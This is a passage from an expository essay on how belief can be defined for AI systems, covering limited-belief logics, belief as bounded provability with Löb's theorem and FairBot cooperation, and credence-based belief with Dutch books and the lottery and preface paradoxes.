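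Low levels may be enough in practice. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, built a working system of this kind, and its experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper supported the idea that reasoning at low levels, which takes little computation, solves typical problems. Both puzzles have fixed rules, so they offer little evidence about a robot's daily work.

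### Does the logic describe belief?

Hadley doubted that logics like Levesque's describe belief at all. In these logics, an agent that believes p must also believe "p or q", "p, or not both q and r", and infinitely many other sentences of the form "p or ...". These sentences differ in meaning, and Hadley found it implausible that an agent with finite resources could believe them all at once.

The number of beliefs alone is not a decisive objection, since a person who can add can readily answer infinitely many sums without storing any of them. It is harder to accept that the agent believes "p or q" when q is about something it has never heard of. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) deals with this by requiring the agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

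Hadley's deeper complaint is that the logics leave out how beliefs change over time. Agents acquire beliefs one after another, and sometimes they derive a conclusion, see that it conflicts with something else they believe, and give up a premise instead of accepting it. Hadley concluded that the logics can at best describe what an agent could justifiably come to believe by tractable means. But if "belief" can include conclusions the agent has not yet drawn, it is no longer obvious why logical omniscience was unacceptable. The remaining objection is that omniscience takes too much computation, and Hadley questioned that too, since people who prove theorems by difficult methods surely end up believing them.

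Klassen and colleagues in effect accept the first part of this criticism. They say that logics with levels describe what an agent would believe if it spent a given amount of effort, and they treat their logic as the specification of a reasoning service. A user gives the service a series of sentences, then a query and a number k, and the service must answer yes exactly when the query is in level k. Having infinitely many beliefs is not a problem here, because the service only has to answer the queries it gets. Rejecting omniscience is not arbitrary either, since a service required to recognize every logical consequence could not do so in a reasonable time. As an account of what a knowledge base should answer, this avoids Hadley's difficulties, but it leaves open what the agent believes before anyone asks.

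Recent work on belief bases, such as *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025), instead defines an agent's explicit beliefs as the sentences stored in its belief base, and its implicit beliefs as whatever follows logically from them. An agent that stores only p then believes "p or q" implicitly but not explicitly. This avoids Hadley's problem of infinitely many explicit beliefs, but it makes explicit belief depend on wording again.

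*A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) proposes a logic in which an agent at level k knows what it believes and does not believe at that level and below. If at level k it does not believe a sentence α about the world, it has no view at that level on whether it would believe α at level k + 1, and would have to do the extra reasoning to find out.

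### Drawing a conclusion as a choice

All these logics count a conclusion as a belief if the agent has the resources to draw it. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, objects that an agent may be able to draw a conclusion but have no reason to. He distinguishes manifest beliefs, the entries in an agent's memory, from constructive beliefs, which the agent works out from them when it needs a basis for action. Working something out is an activity, and activities are usually judged by whether their expected benefits justify the time and effort they take. Logic does not determine which of the conclusions that follow from the entries in memory are worth drawing.

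In one of Doyle's examples, someone is looking for a book that is in stock at one of three shops, with probability 2/3 for shop A and 1/6 each for B and C. Someone who reasons by cases must consider all three shops. But if B and C are in dangerous places, it may be sensible to assume that the book is in A, go there, and give up if it is not. An agent faces a similar choice when its beliefs contradict each other. If neighborhood gossip conflicts with Newtonian mechanics, logic shows that they cannot both be right, but the agent chooses which one to act on according to its preferences between its beliefs.

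Doyle also argues that no fixed limit captures what an agent can work out, because the agent can postpone a deadline or take notes to extend its memory. Preferences play a role too, and they may change over time. He concludes from both points that no static logic can capture every useful notion of belief.

His example of deliberate ignorance is less convincing. Rascal, a tax cheat, lives in a country that executes people who knowingly evade a tax but only fines those who overlook one, so he decides not to read the tax code. But Rascal is refusing new information, and Levesque's logic is about conclusions from information the agent already has. The example would fit better if Rascal knew the code by heart and chose not to apply it to his accounts.

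The reasoning service is compatible with part of Doyle's point, because Klassen and colleagues expect a separate mechanism in the agent to decide how much effort to spend on each query. Doyle thinks this division is seldom practical, since programs often use the same rules to draw conclusions and to decide what to do next. His own proposal is even harder to build. He admits that an agent generally cannot compare all the sets of beliefs it might construct, and suggests approximations such as default rules.

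An agent that chooses beliefs for their usefulness may also believe things it thinks unlikely. Doyle describes a castaway who has only a remote chance of rescue but will survive longer with an unshakable belief in it. He considers it rational for the castaway to believe each day that rescue will come that day. The castaway then believes in the rescue while giving it a low probability. Whether "I'll be rescued today" is a lie depends on which of these attitudes we count as the belief that honesty requires the castaway to report.

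## Belief as what can be proved within a time limit

Case splits and rounds of resolution measure effort only for the reasoning methods that use them. Time is a more general measure. Under a simple definition based on time, an agent believes a sentence S exactly when its belief base contains S or it could prove S from that base, in a specified logic L, within time T.

Hadley, who formulated the definition, saw some support for it in ordinary speech. If a friend agrees after a second's thought that some carpenters are poets, we readily say that she already believed it, but not if she has to think for a long time.

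Hadley drew the definition from the logic of awareness that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. In that logic, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if and only if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. Implicit belief includes endless consequences, and which of them the agent explicitly believes depends on how we interpret awareness. It can mean having the necessary concepts, but Fagin and Halpern also suggested that an agent might count as aware of whatever it could derive in time T. If the agent's rules are sound, it already implicitly believes anything it can derive, because that follows from its base, so explicit belief amounts to derivability within T.

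"Awareness" is a strange name for the ability to prove a sentence within a time limit, since someone can understand "8,191 is prime" without knowing how to prove it. Hadley complained that Fagin and Halpern used the word in unusual senses while defending it with examples from everyday language.

### The proof budget for 8,191

For example, a prover, a program that searches for proofs, might have a belief base containing the definition of a prime, the rules of division and a list of the primes up to 89. The time limit T counts only trial divisions, not the short argument at the end of the proof.

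If T is ten divisions, the prover can work through the primes from 2 to 29 and show that none of them divides 8,191. It can also show that 8,191 has at most two prime factors, because three factors of at least 31 would multiply to at least 29,791. But it can't rule out two, so it does not believe that 8,191 is prime. If T is 24 divisions, it does believe this, even before it has done any of them. The definition leaves out any confidence the prover might reasonably have gained from the first ten divisions.

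A prover with a limit of ten can show with one division that 2 does not divide 8,191, and it can do the same for each of the other 23 primes. It therefore believes each of the 24 facts, but not the conclusion that follows from them together, that 8,191 is prime. This is the failure of closure that led Konolige to put his limit inside the rules.

The budget needed also depends on what is in the base. Since 8,191 = 2¹³ − 1, a theorem of number theory implies that each of its prime divisors leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26. The only such primes up to 89 are 53 and 79. A prover that has this theorem and the equation in its base needs only two divisions, so it believes that 8,191 is prime even with a limit of ten.

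Levesque had weakened the logic to keep reasoning fast. Hadley preferred not to restrict L in advance, because what matters is whether the agent can in fact discover the truth of S in time T. He pointed out that programs of the 1980s could already quickly prove many difficult theorems of full first-order logic.

With a strong logic, however, a time limit offers little protection against contradictions. If the base contains the false equation 8,191 = 90 × 91, a single multiplication gives 8,190 and contradicts it. Once the prover has both p and "not p", classical logic lets it derive any sentence q in two steps. It infers "p or q" from p, then uses "not p" to infer q. The prover would therefore believe almost any sentence short enough to write down before the time runs out.

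### One inference at a time

Mark Jago, who had argued against Hintikka's repairs, modeled bounded agents as reasoning one step at a time. In his models, a state is the finite set of sentences the agent has accepted so far. Each time the agent applies a rule, it moves to a new state with one more sentence. The agent believes only what is in its current state, though it may come to believe conclusions it has not yet drawn. This also answers Hadley's complaint that logics of belief leave out time.

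Usually several rules apply at once, so the system could proceed in different ways. Some path of n steps may lead to S even though most others don't. The words "could prove" in the time-limited definition leave it unclear whether one such path is enough for the system to believe S.

What a system can prove within a time limit depends on the order in which it searches. The number that o3-mini wrongly called prime, 6,340,427, has 1,861 as its smaller factor. A prover that tries prime divisors in ascending order reaches 1,861 at the 284th division. One that starts just below the square root and works downwards reaches it at the 85th, so with a limit of 100 divisions, only the second prover finds out that the number is not prime. A prover that happened to start with 1,861 would need only one division. If the existence of such a short proof were enough for belief, any system allowed one division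 would believe that the number is composite. That would include o3-mini, and its mistake would count as a lie. To avoid this, "could prove" has to refer to the order in which the system actually searches, which is part of what Kaplan and Schubert called the control mechanism.

### What a system can prove about its own proofs

If belief is provability, a system has beliefs about its own beliefs when it proves things about its own proofs. Arithmetic is rich enough for this, because mathematicians can encode sentences and proofs as numbers. Leave the time limit aside for now, and write □φ for "the system can prove φ". The sentence □φ → φ then means that if the system can prove φ, φ is true. A system that proved this for every φ would have shown that its own proofs are trustworthy. In 1955 the logician Martin Hugo Löb proved a theorem that makes this impossible for any system worth trusting:

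If a system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for stronger systems of the same kind. Ahrenbach (2024) gives a twelve-line derivation in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. In outline, suppose the system proves □φ → φ.

1. Construct a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "If the system can prove ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. If the system can prove ψ, it can also prove □ψ → φ, which is equivalent. By checking its proof of ψ, it can prove □ψ as well, and modus ponens then gives φ. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
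3. Combining this with □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. Because it has a proof of ψ, it can prove □ψ. With step 3, this gives φ.

If a system proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and in classical logic everything else follows. A system can safely prove some individual cases, such as "If this system proves that 8,191 is prime, then 8,191 is prime", because it can prove that 8,191 is prime anyway. If it proved the same statement about 6,340,427, it would also prove, falsely, that 6,340,427 is prime.

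Ahrenbach shows that standard logics of belief run into the same difficulty. The most common one, KD45, has an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. This implies that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true, because an "if" sentence with a false first half is always true. Agents in KD45 believe every theorem of the logic, so they believe this one. Löb's theorem, applied to belief instead of provability, then implies that the agent believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out. The argument requires agents that can form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach argues that people can, as in "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and proposes weaker axioms that avoid the problem.

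The argument also requires agents that believe every theorem, and no agent with a time limit does. Löb's theorem might therefore seem to be a problem only for idealized reasoners.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) presents the result as applying to real theorem provers and formal verification software. These have limited memory and time, which a maximum proof length conveniently represents.

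Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement that mentions the number k. In a recent formulation, the bounded theorem is:

If a system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number, then φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold.

The argument resembles Löb's, but every step must now fit within the limit. The step that takes the most proof length is going from having a proof to proving that it exists. If ψ has a proof of ℓ symbols, proving inside the system that such a proof exists requires describing it and checking it line by line, which takes a longer proof. Critch assumed that the length of this longer proof grows in proportion to ℓ.

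### FairBotₖ

Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who cannot see each other's plans are expected to defect and get 0.

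Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the definition of belief limits proof length instead of time, FairBotₖ cooperates exactly when it believes that its opponent will.

As long as the system proves only truths, FairBotₖ never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because there is no proof that such an opponent cooperates. It therefore defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent always cooperates, a proof exists, and FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates once k is large enough.

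When two copies of FairBotₖ play each other, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This looks circular, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Let φ[k] be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ".

1. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it, and FairBotₖ cooperates.
2. The system can establish this from the program's source code, so it proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k.
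3. By the bounded theorem, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold.
4. Above that threshold, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Each copy believes that the other will cooperate, and the belief is true because both copies act on it. Löb's theorem, which prevents a system from proving that all its proofs are trustworthy, also lets each copy reach this useful belief.

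### Objections, repairs and unknown costs

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, doubted that the threshold was usable. The axioms of Peano arithmetic describe the counting numbers, but they also fit structures with extra "non-standard" numbers, each larger than every ordinary one. If the threshold were non-standard, no real program could run long enough to find the proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a form of the theorem that excludes this possibility. Their threshold is an ordinary number, and when k is above it, the theorem guarantees a real proof, a string of at most k symbols.

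They also removed Critch's assumption about proof length. They proved that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists, and the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. For large ℓ, doubling ℓ multiplies such a bound by about 65,000. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only applies it to proofs whose length is some power of the logarithm of k, and a polynomial in that length is still much smaller than k when k is very large. The whole theory, including the cooperation of two copies of FairBotₖ, is now proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Agents built on language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 prove the polynomial bound.

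The same work shows how FairBotₖ plays against CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. For every k, it is true that FairBotₖ defects, but CupodBot never finds a proof of this within its limit.

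Duclaux and colleagues also showed that a program that defects if it can prove "If I cooperate, my opponent will defect" defects against everyone when k is large enough. This corrected a published example from 2022, in which Critch and two coauthors stated that the program cooperates with one that always cooperates. A proof of the quoted sentence would make the program defect, which would make the "if" part false and the whole sentence true, so a proof exists by the bounded theorem. The program therefore believes that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect, even when the opponent always cooperates.

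Nobody knows how large k must be for two copies of FairBotₖ to cooperate. The proof in Lean shows that a threshold exists but does not compute it. As a rough indication of the difficulty, (log₂ k)¹⁶ does not fall below k until k has about 33 digits, and no computer could search all proofs up to that length. The true threshold may be far lower. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the smallest possible overhead in Löb's theorem as an open problem: given a k-symbol proof of □φ → φ, how long must the shortest proof of φ be? With an explicit bound, a programmer would know what budget to set.

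We also don't know how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic of 2026, an agent at level k knows at that level what it does not believe. A prover that reasons about its own proofs cannot always show within its limit that it has no proof. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, since it would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If the system could always prove within k symbols that such a search fails, it could prove within k symbols that this program defects. The program would then have found that proof, which is impossible.

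Some search failures therefore can't be proved within the limit set for the search itself. How far past that limit a proof must go depends on a question about consistency. For any given n, a system of this kind can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some fixed ε above 0. It is unknown whether about n symbols are enough. The outcomes of some games are therefore also unknown, such as FairBotₖ against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. That program cooperates with FairBotₖ, but only because its search fails, and FairBotₖ may be unable to prove this within its own limit.

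### Eleven days and Fermat's Last Theorem

The definition does not specify T. If T is zero, an agent believes only the sentences in its base. If T is unlimited, it believes everything it can prove. Hadley objected that T could be arbitrarily large, which takes the definition far from ordinary usage. If T is measured in seconds, a faster processor gives a program new beliefs without any new information. Counting symbols or divisions instead avoids this, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

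Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much can depend on that choice. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a team of AI agents built on language models wrote a complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days.

If we treat the team as a single system and assume that its belief base initially contained only axioms and computer-checked results, then when it came to believe the theorem depends on T, even though the agents and their work are the same. If T is 11 days, the system believed the theorem from the first day. If T is one day, it came to believe the theorem when one day of work remained. If T is one minute, it came to believe it at the very end.

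Hadley's other objection was that an agent may never derive what it could derive, because it is busy thinking about something else. If the agents had spent those 11 days on a different project, they would never have written this proof. But with T set to 11 days, the definition would still count them as believing the theorem, along with every other theorem they could have proved in that time. Replacing "could prove" with "would prove if asked" is an improvement for short limits, since we can ask and wait, but for long limits it makes beliefs very hard to discover. Before the project, the only sure way to find out whether the agents would succeed was to let them try.

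Whose beliefs we mean also matters, because one agent might have proved a lemma during the work that another had not yet seen. Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper has a separate logic for such cases that treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters can contradict one another. In this logic, part of the team can believe the lemma before the rest does.

The assumption about the belief base is the most questionable part of this example. Language models' training text contains many statements that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. If a system is allowed to store what it learns from reliable sources, the theorem could have been in the base from the start. The 11 days would then have produced a proof but no new belief, whatever the value of T.

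People rely on testimony in the same way. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem could not follow its proof, so a definition that excluded testimony would imply that they don't believe it. But a definition that allows testimony needs a rule about which sources to trust, and neither L nor T provides one. A proof checker needs a stricter rule, because a user of Lean could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line, which would show only that the user had assumed it.

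The choice also affects how we judge what a system tells people. Suppose one of these models had told a user before the project that the theorem was true. This was an honest report if the model's beliefs could include testimony. If they could include only what it could prove within a minute, the model asserted something it did not believe, though it was not lying, because it did not believe the theorem was false.

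## Belief as a degree of confidence

Under a definition based on proof, a system cannot believe a sentence that it has good evidence for but cannot prove. Most of what a robot needs to know, such as whether somebody is about to walk into its path, is of this kind. In 1988 the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman proposed that a machine's belief is its estimate of the probability that a proposition is true. According to Hadley, Cheeseman also suggested that researchers concentrate on degrees of belief instead of a sharp line between believing and not believing.

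The idea of probability behind this proposal appeared earlier in *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985), which defined the probability of a proposition, given particular evidence, as a number from 0 to 1 that measures an entity's belief in it. The better-known definition treats probability as a frequency, the share of past trials in which something happened. Cheeseman objected that this definition gives no probability for anything nobody has tried, and that after one success in one trial it makes the next success certain. Under his definition, two observers with different evidence can give the same proposition different probabilities without either being mistaken.

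Cheeseman also suggested how a robot might calculate a degree of confidence. To estimate how likely a person is to enter its work area during an operation, the robot generates random scenarios that fit what it knows and calculates the probability of those in which someone enters. If nobody enters in 980 of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, its credence that nobody will enter is 0.98.

### The laws of probability

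Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Writing P(A) for the credence in A, these are:

1. P(A) is never below 0.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Since "A or not A" is a tautology, the credences in A and "not A" must add up to 1. It also follows that if A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. Some versions of the second law cover every necessary truth, so they require an agent to be completely certain that 8,191 is prime even if it has not done any division to check.

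To take account of evidence, an agent uses conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of the credence in E that also belongs to H:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Bayes' rule follows from this definition:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

An agent that learns E, and nothing else, should adopt P(H given E) as its new credence in H.

Cheeseman applied this to a puzzle from Buchanan and Shortliffe's work on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgment of specialists. A medical expert agreed that three laboratory observations made it 0.7 likely that a patient's infection was streptococcus. The expert was uneasy, however, about the consequence that some other organism was 0.3 likely, because the observations did not seem to be evidence against streptococcus at all. Cheeseman replied that this ignores the credence before the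 observations. Suppose that it was 0.01, and that the observations have a probability of 0.924 if the organism is streptococcus and 0.004 if it is not. Then:

P(E) = 0.924 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.99 = 0.0132

P(H given E) = 0.00924 / 0.0132 = 0.7

The credence that it is some other organism has fallen from 0.99 to 0.3, so the observations count heavily in favor of streptococcus.

Conflicting evidence is less of a problem for credences than for a belief base. A later observation that points away from streptococcus lowers the credence, and the agent does not have to delete a sentence or choose which premise to give up. But if the agent is already certain, with a credence of 0 or 1, nothing it learns will change that credence. And if it gave the evidence itself a credence of 0, it would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes' rule.

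### Bets and accuracy

Cheeseman took his justification for the laws from the physicist Richard Cox, who derived them from general requirements on any numerical measure of plausibility. One requirement is that the order in which an agent considers its evidence should not matter. An older argument is based on betting. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. De Finetti identified a degree of belief with the rate at which a person will bet. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A regards 0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.

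Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in "not A". It will pay 0.60 for a bet on each.

| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two bets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Return on the bet on A | 1.00 | 0 |
| Return on the bet on "not A" | 0 | 1.00 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. For example, if an agent has credence 0.4 in both a claim and its negation, a bookmaker could buy a bet on each from the agent for a total of 0.80. If each bet pays 1 when it wins, the bookmaker collects 1 whether the claim is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes similar ways to exploit any violation of the three laws of probability. Conversely, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's credences obey these laws, no finite set of bets at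 its own rates guarantees it a loss.

The argument assumes that an agent's credences determine the prices at which it will buy and sell bets, and that the price of several bets together is the sum of their separate prices. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the second assumption the "Package Principle". An agent could violate it by paying 0.60 for either of two bets alone but refusing to pay 1.20 for both, having noticed that together they are worth exactly 1. It could also refuse to bet at all. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that incoherence can guarantee a profit too, since an agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 might buy both bets for 0.80 and collect 1. But a coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would accept the same offer if it takes any bet that is fair or better than fair. Incoherence therefore gives no advantage here, and it exposes the agent to a loss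 that coherence would prevent.

A rival argument judges credences by their accuracy. One common penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances of each credence from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in "not A" have a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 in each have a penalty of 0.50, so the second pair is always more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) presents the general theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out, while no alternative has this advantage over a coherent set. The theorem holds for every continuous measure on which each coherent set of credences has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same credences.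 This argument does not depend on betting, but it assumes that closeness to the truth is what makes credences good and that a measure of this kind captures it. Ben Levinstein objects that the importance of being right about something can depend on what is true. For example, someone's well-being may matter a great deal to you if you meet and fall in love, and much less if you never meet. The argument fails if the measure allows for this.

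Coherence still leaves an agent a lot of freedom in choosing its credences. Suppose a robot learns that a die is loaded but not which number it favors. It could coherently assign a credence of 0.5 to a six and 0.1 to each other number. Cheeseman held that ideal believers with the same information should arrive at the same credences, so he recommended spreading credence as evenly as the information allows, which gives 1/6 for each number.

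It isn't always obvious how to spread probability evenly. Cheeseman considered a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. If that is all we know, he thought equal areas should have equal probability, which favors latitudes near the equator because he took the ocean to be roughly diamond-shaped. If we also know that the ship followed an order to sail to a certain latitude, but couldn't make out which one, he gave each latitude the same probability. He admitted that complex cases require careful analysis of the particular problem. Two builders who analyze a problem differently may therefore give their robots different credences from the same data.

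### What choices reveal

An agent can use its credences to choose between actions by calculating each action's expected utility. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Getting wet has a value of −10, carrying an umbrella has a value of −2 in any weather, and staying dry without one has a value of 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −2, and leaving it behind has an expected utility of (0.3 × −10) + (0.7 × 0) = −3, so this person takes it.

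An observer cannot work backwards from the umbrella to the credence of 0.3. Somebody else might think rain twice as likely, mind getting wet half as much, and find an umbrella more of a nuisance in the sunshine than in the rain:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in rain | −2 | −1 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in dry weather | −2 | −3.5 |
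| Value of no umbrella in rain | −10 | −5 |
| Value of no umbrella in dry weather | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | −2 | −2 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | −3 | −3 |

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.3 in rain and another has a credence of 0.6. If the second person values every outcome in rain half as much as the first does, and every outcome in dry weather 1.75 times as much, each possible action has the same expected utility for both, and they will always make the same choice. Observing more of their choices would therefore not reveal their different credences. We can use bets on rain to tell them apart only if we assume that a dollar is worth as much to each of them in rain as in dry weather.

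Ramsey first treated a degree of belief as a psychological fact, roughly how far someone is prepared to act on the belief. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he reinterpreted it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. This makes it less surprising that we can use someone's choices to test their degrees of belief and values only in combination. This difficulty may not arise with a robot, because its builders may have written its values into the program and may be able to read its degrees of belief from memory.

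### The threshold view and the lottery

People also say that they believe something without giving a number. The Lockean thesis connects such beliefs to credences through a belief threshold. It holds that a rational agent believes a proposition outright if its credence is above the threshold, and suspends judgment if it is below. The thesis is named after John Locke, who suggested that belief is just a high enough degree of confidence, but Richard Foley was the first to state it explicitly, in 1992.

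How much an agent cares about avoiding error can determine the threshold. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and suspending judgment has value 0. Believing a proposition with credence p then has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.99. Two agents with the same evidence and credence of 0.65 can therefore differ in what they believe. An agent with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and believes the proposition, while one with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of about 0.67 and doesn't.

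A high threshold also makes it harder to show that anyone has lied. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.99 makes a false statement and has a credence of 0.05 in it. Its credence in the negation is 0.95, which is too low for belief. By the usual definition, the system has not lied, even though it thought the statement was very probably false.

The best-known problem for the threshold view is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. One version involves a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and an agent with a threshold of 0.99.

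1. The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so the agent believes that it will lose.
2. The same is true of each of the other 999 tickets.
3. The agent is certain that one ticket will win.

These beliefs cannot all be true. If the agent's beliefs were closed under conjunction, so that it believed "A and B" whenever it believed A and believed B, it would also believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, which it knows to be false. On the threshold view, an agent can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". The credence that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is 0.998, and it falls by 0.001 with each further ticket. With nine tickets it is 0.991, which is still enough for belief, but with eleven it is 0.989, which is not.

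Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs with a larger lottery. Only a threshold of certainty would avoid it, but then the agent would believe hardly anything about the world.

### The preface paradox and the ways out

David Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, described a related puzzle in 1965. A careful author believes each statement in their book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and the author's credence in each is 0.995. The credence that they are all true is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.007, so the credence that at least one is false is about 0.993. With a threshold of 0.99, the author believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

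One response, which Kyburg favored, is to give up closure under conjunction. An agent can then believe two things separately without believing their conjunction, which Levesque's logic doesn't allow. This seems reasonable if we think of each belief as carrying a small doubt, equal to 1 minus its credence. The doubt about a conjunction can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its parts. An agent can therefore safely combine a few nearly certain premises, but it has to track the accumulated doubt, much as Konolige's counter adds up steps.

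This leaves the agent with beliefs it knows are inconsistent. But holding them is not a mistake under the scoring that produced the threshold. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −99, believing of every ticket that it will lose scores 999 − 99 = 900 points whichever ticket wins, while suspending judgment on all of them scores 0. The beliefs cause trouble if the agent copies them into a belief base and gives them to a prover that uses classical logic, because the prover can combine them with the fact that one ticket will win and derive any statement.

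Another response is to deny that the agent believes ticket 1 will lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes that some people find it intuitive that a rational ticket holder may treat losing as an open question despite a credence of 0.9999, yet believe her son is at school even though her credence in that is lower. If they are right, no threshold can separate what she believes from what she doesn't, and belief must require something besides high credence. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, for instance, requires that the credence stay high when the agent learns things compatible with its beliefs. But a response that only excludes lotteries doesn't solve the preface paradox, because the author there has specific evidence for each claim. It would be odd to say that someone who has checked all the claims believes none of them.

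Cheeseman's proposal suggests a more radical solution: reasoning with credences and doing without outright belief. He still allowed a system to treat a matter as certain and use logic, which is usually easier, when its probability is so close to 0 or 1 that it is "beyond reasonable doubt". That shortcut can be dangerous when a mistake would cause serious harm. If the robot in the work area rounds its credence of 0.98 up to certainty, it may swing its arm at full speed. An expected-utility calculation that includes the remaining 0.02 might favor waiting, because hitting someone is so much worse than losing a few seconds.

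Threshold beliefs also differ from AGM's in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.995 that a restaurant is open, then sees that the lights are off. This does not contradict its belief, so AGM requires the agent to keep it. If the agent's credence falls to 0.9, below the threshold, the threshold view requires it to suspend judgment, which seems more sensible.

### Does a credence need to be believed?

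Hadley accepted that belief sometimes comes in degrees but objected to calling every probability estimate a belief. It is strange to say that we believe a proposition we consider only 15% likely. We may believe that it is 15% likely, but then we believe a statement about its probability. A defender of the threshold view can agree, since 15% is far below any plausible threshold. The objection does show that Cheeseman uses "belief" as a technical term. His definition counts a machine's low estimate for a proposition as a belief about that proposition, although in ordinary English we would say the machine disbelieves it.

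Hadley's other objection is that the definition leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a machine gives the proposition P a probability of 15%. If believing something always means giving it a probability, then to believe "P is 15% likely" the machine must give that statement a probability too, perhaps 90%. To believe that the statement is 90% likely, it would need a third probability, and so on without end. Hadley argued that at some point the machine must simply accept a judgment and record it. He thought we may regard this record, however it is implemented, as an entry in the belief base with the form "P is x% likely". If he is right, Cheeseman's definition depends on one of the definitions it was supposed to replace.

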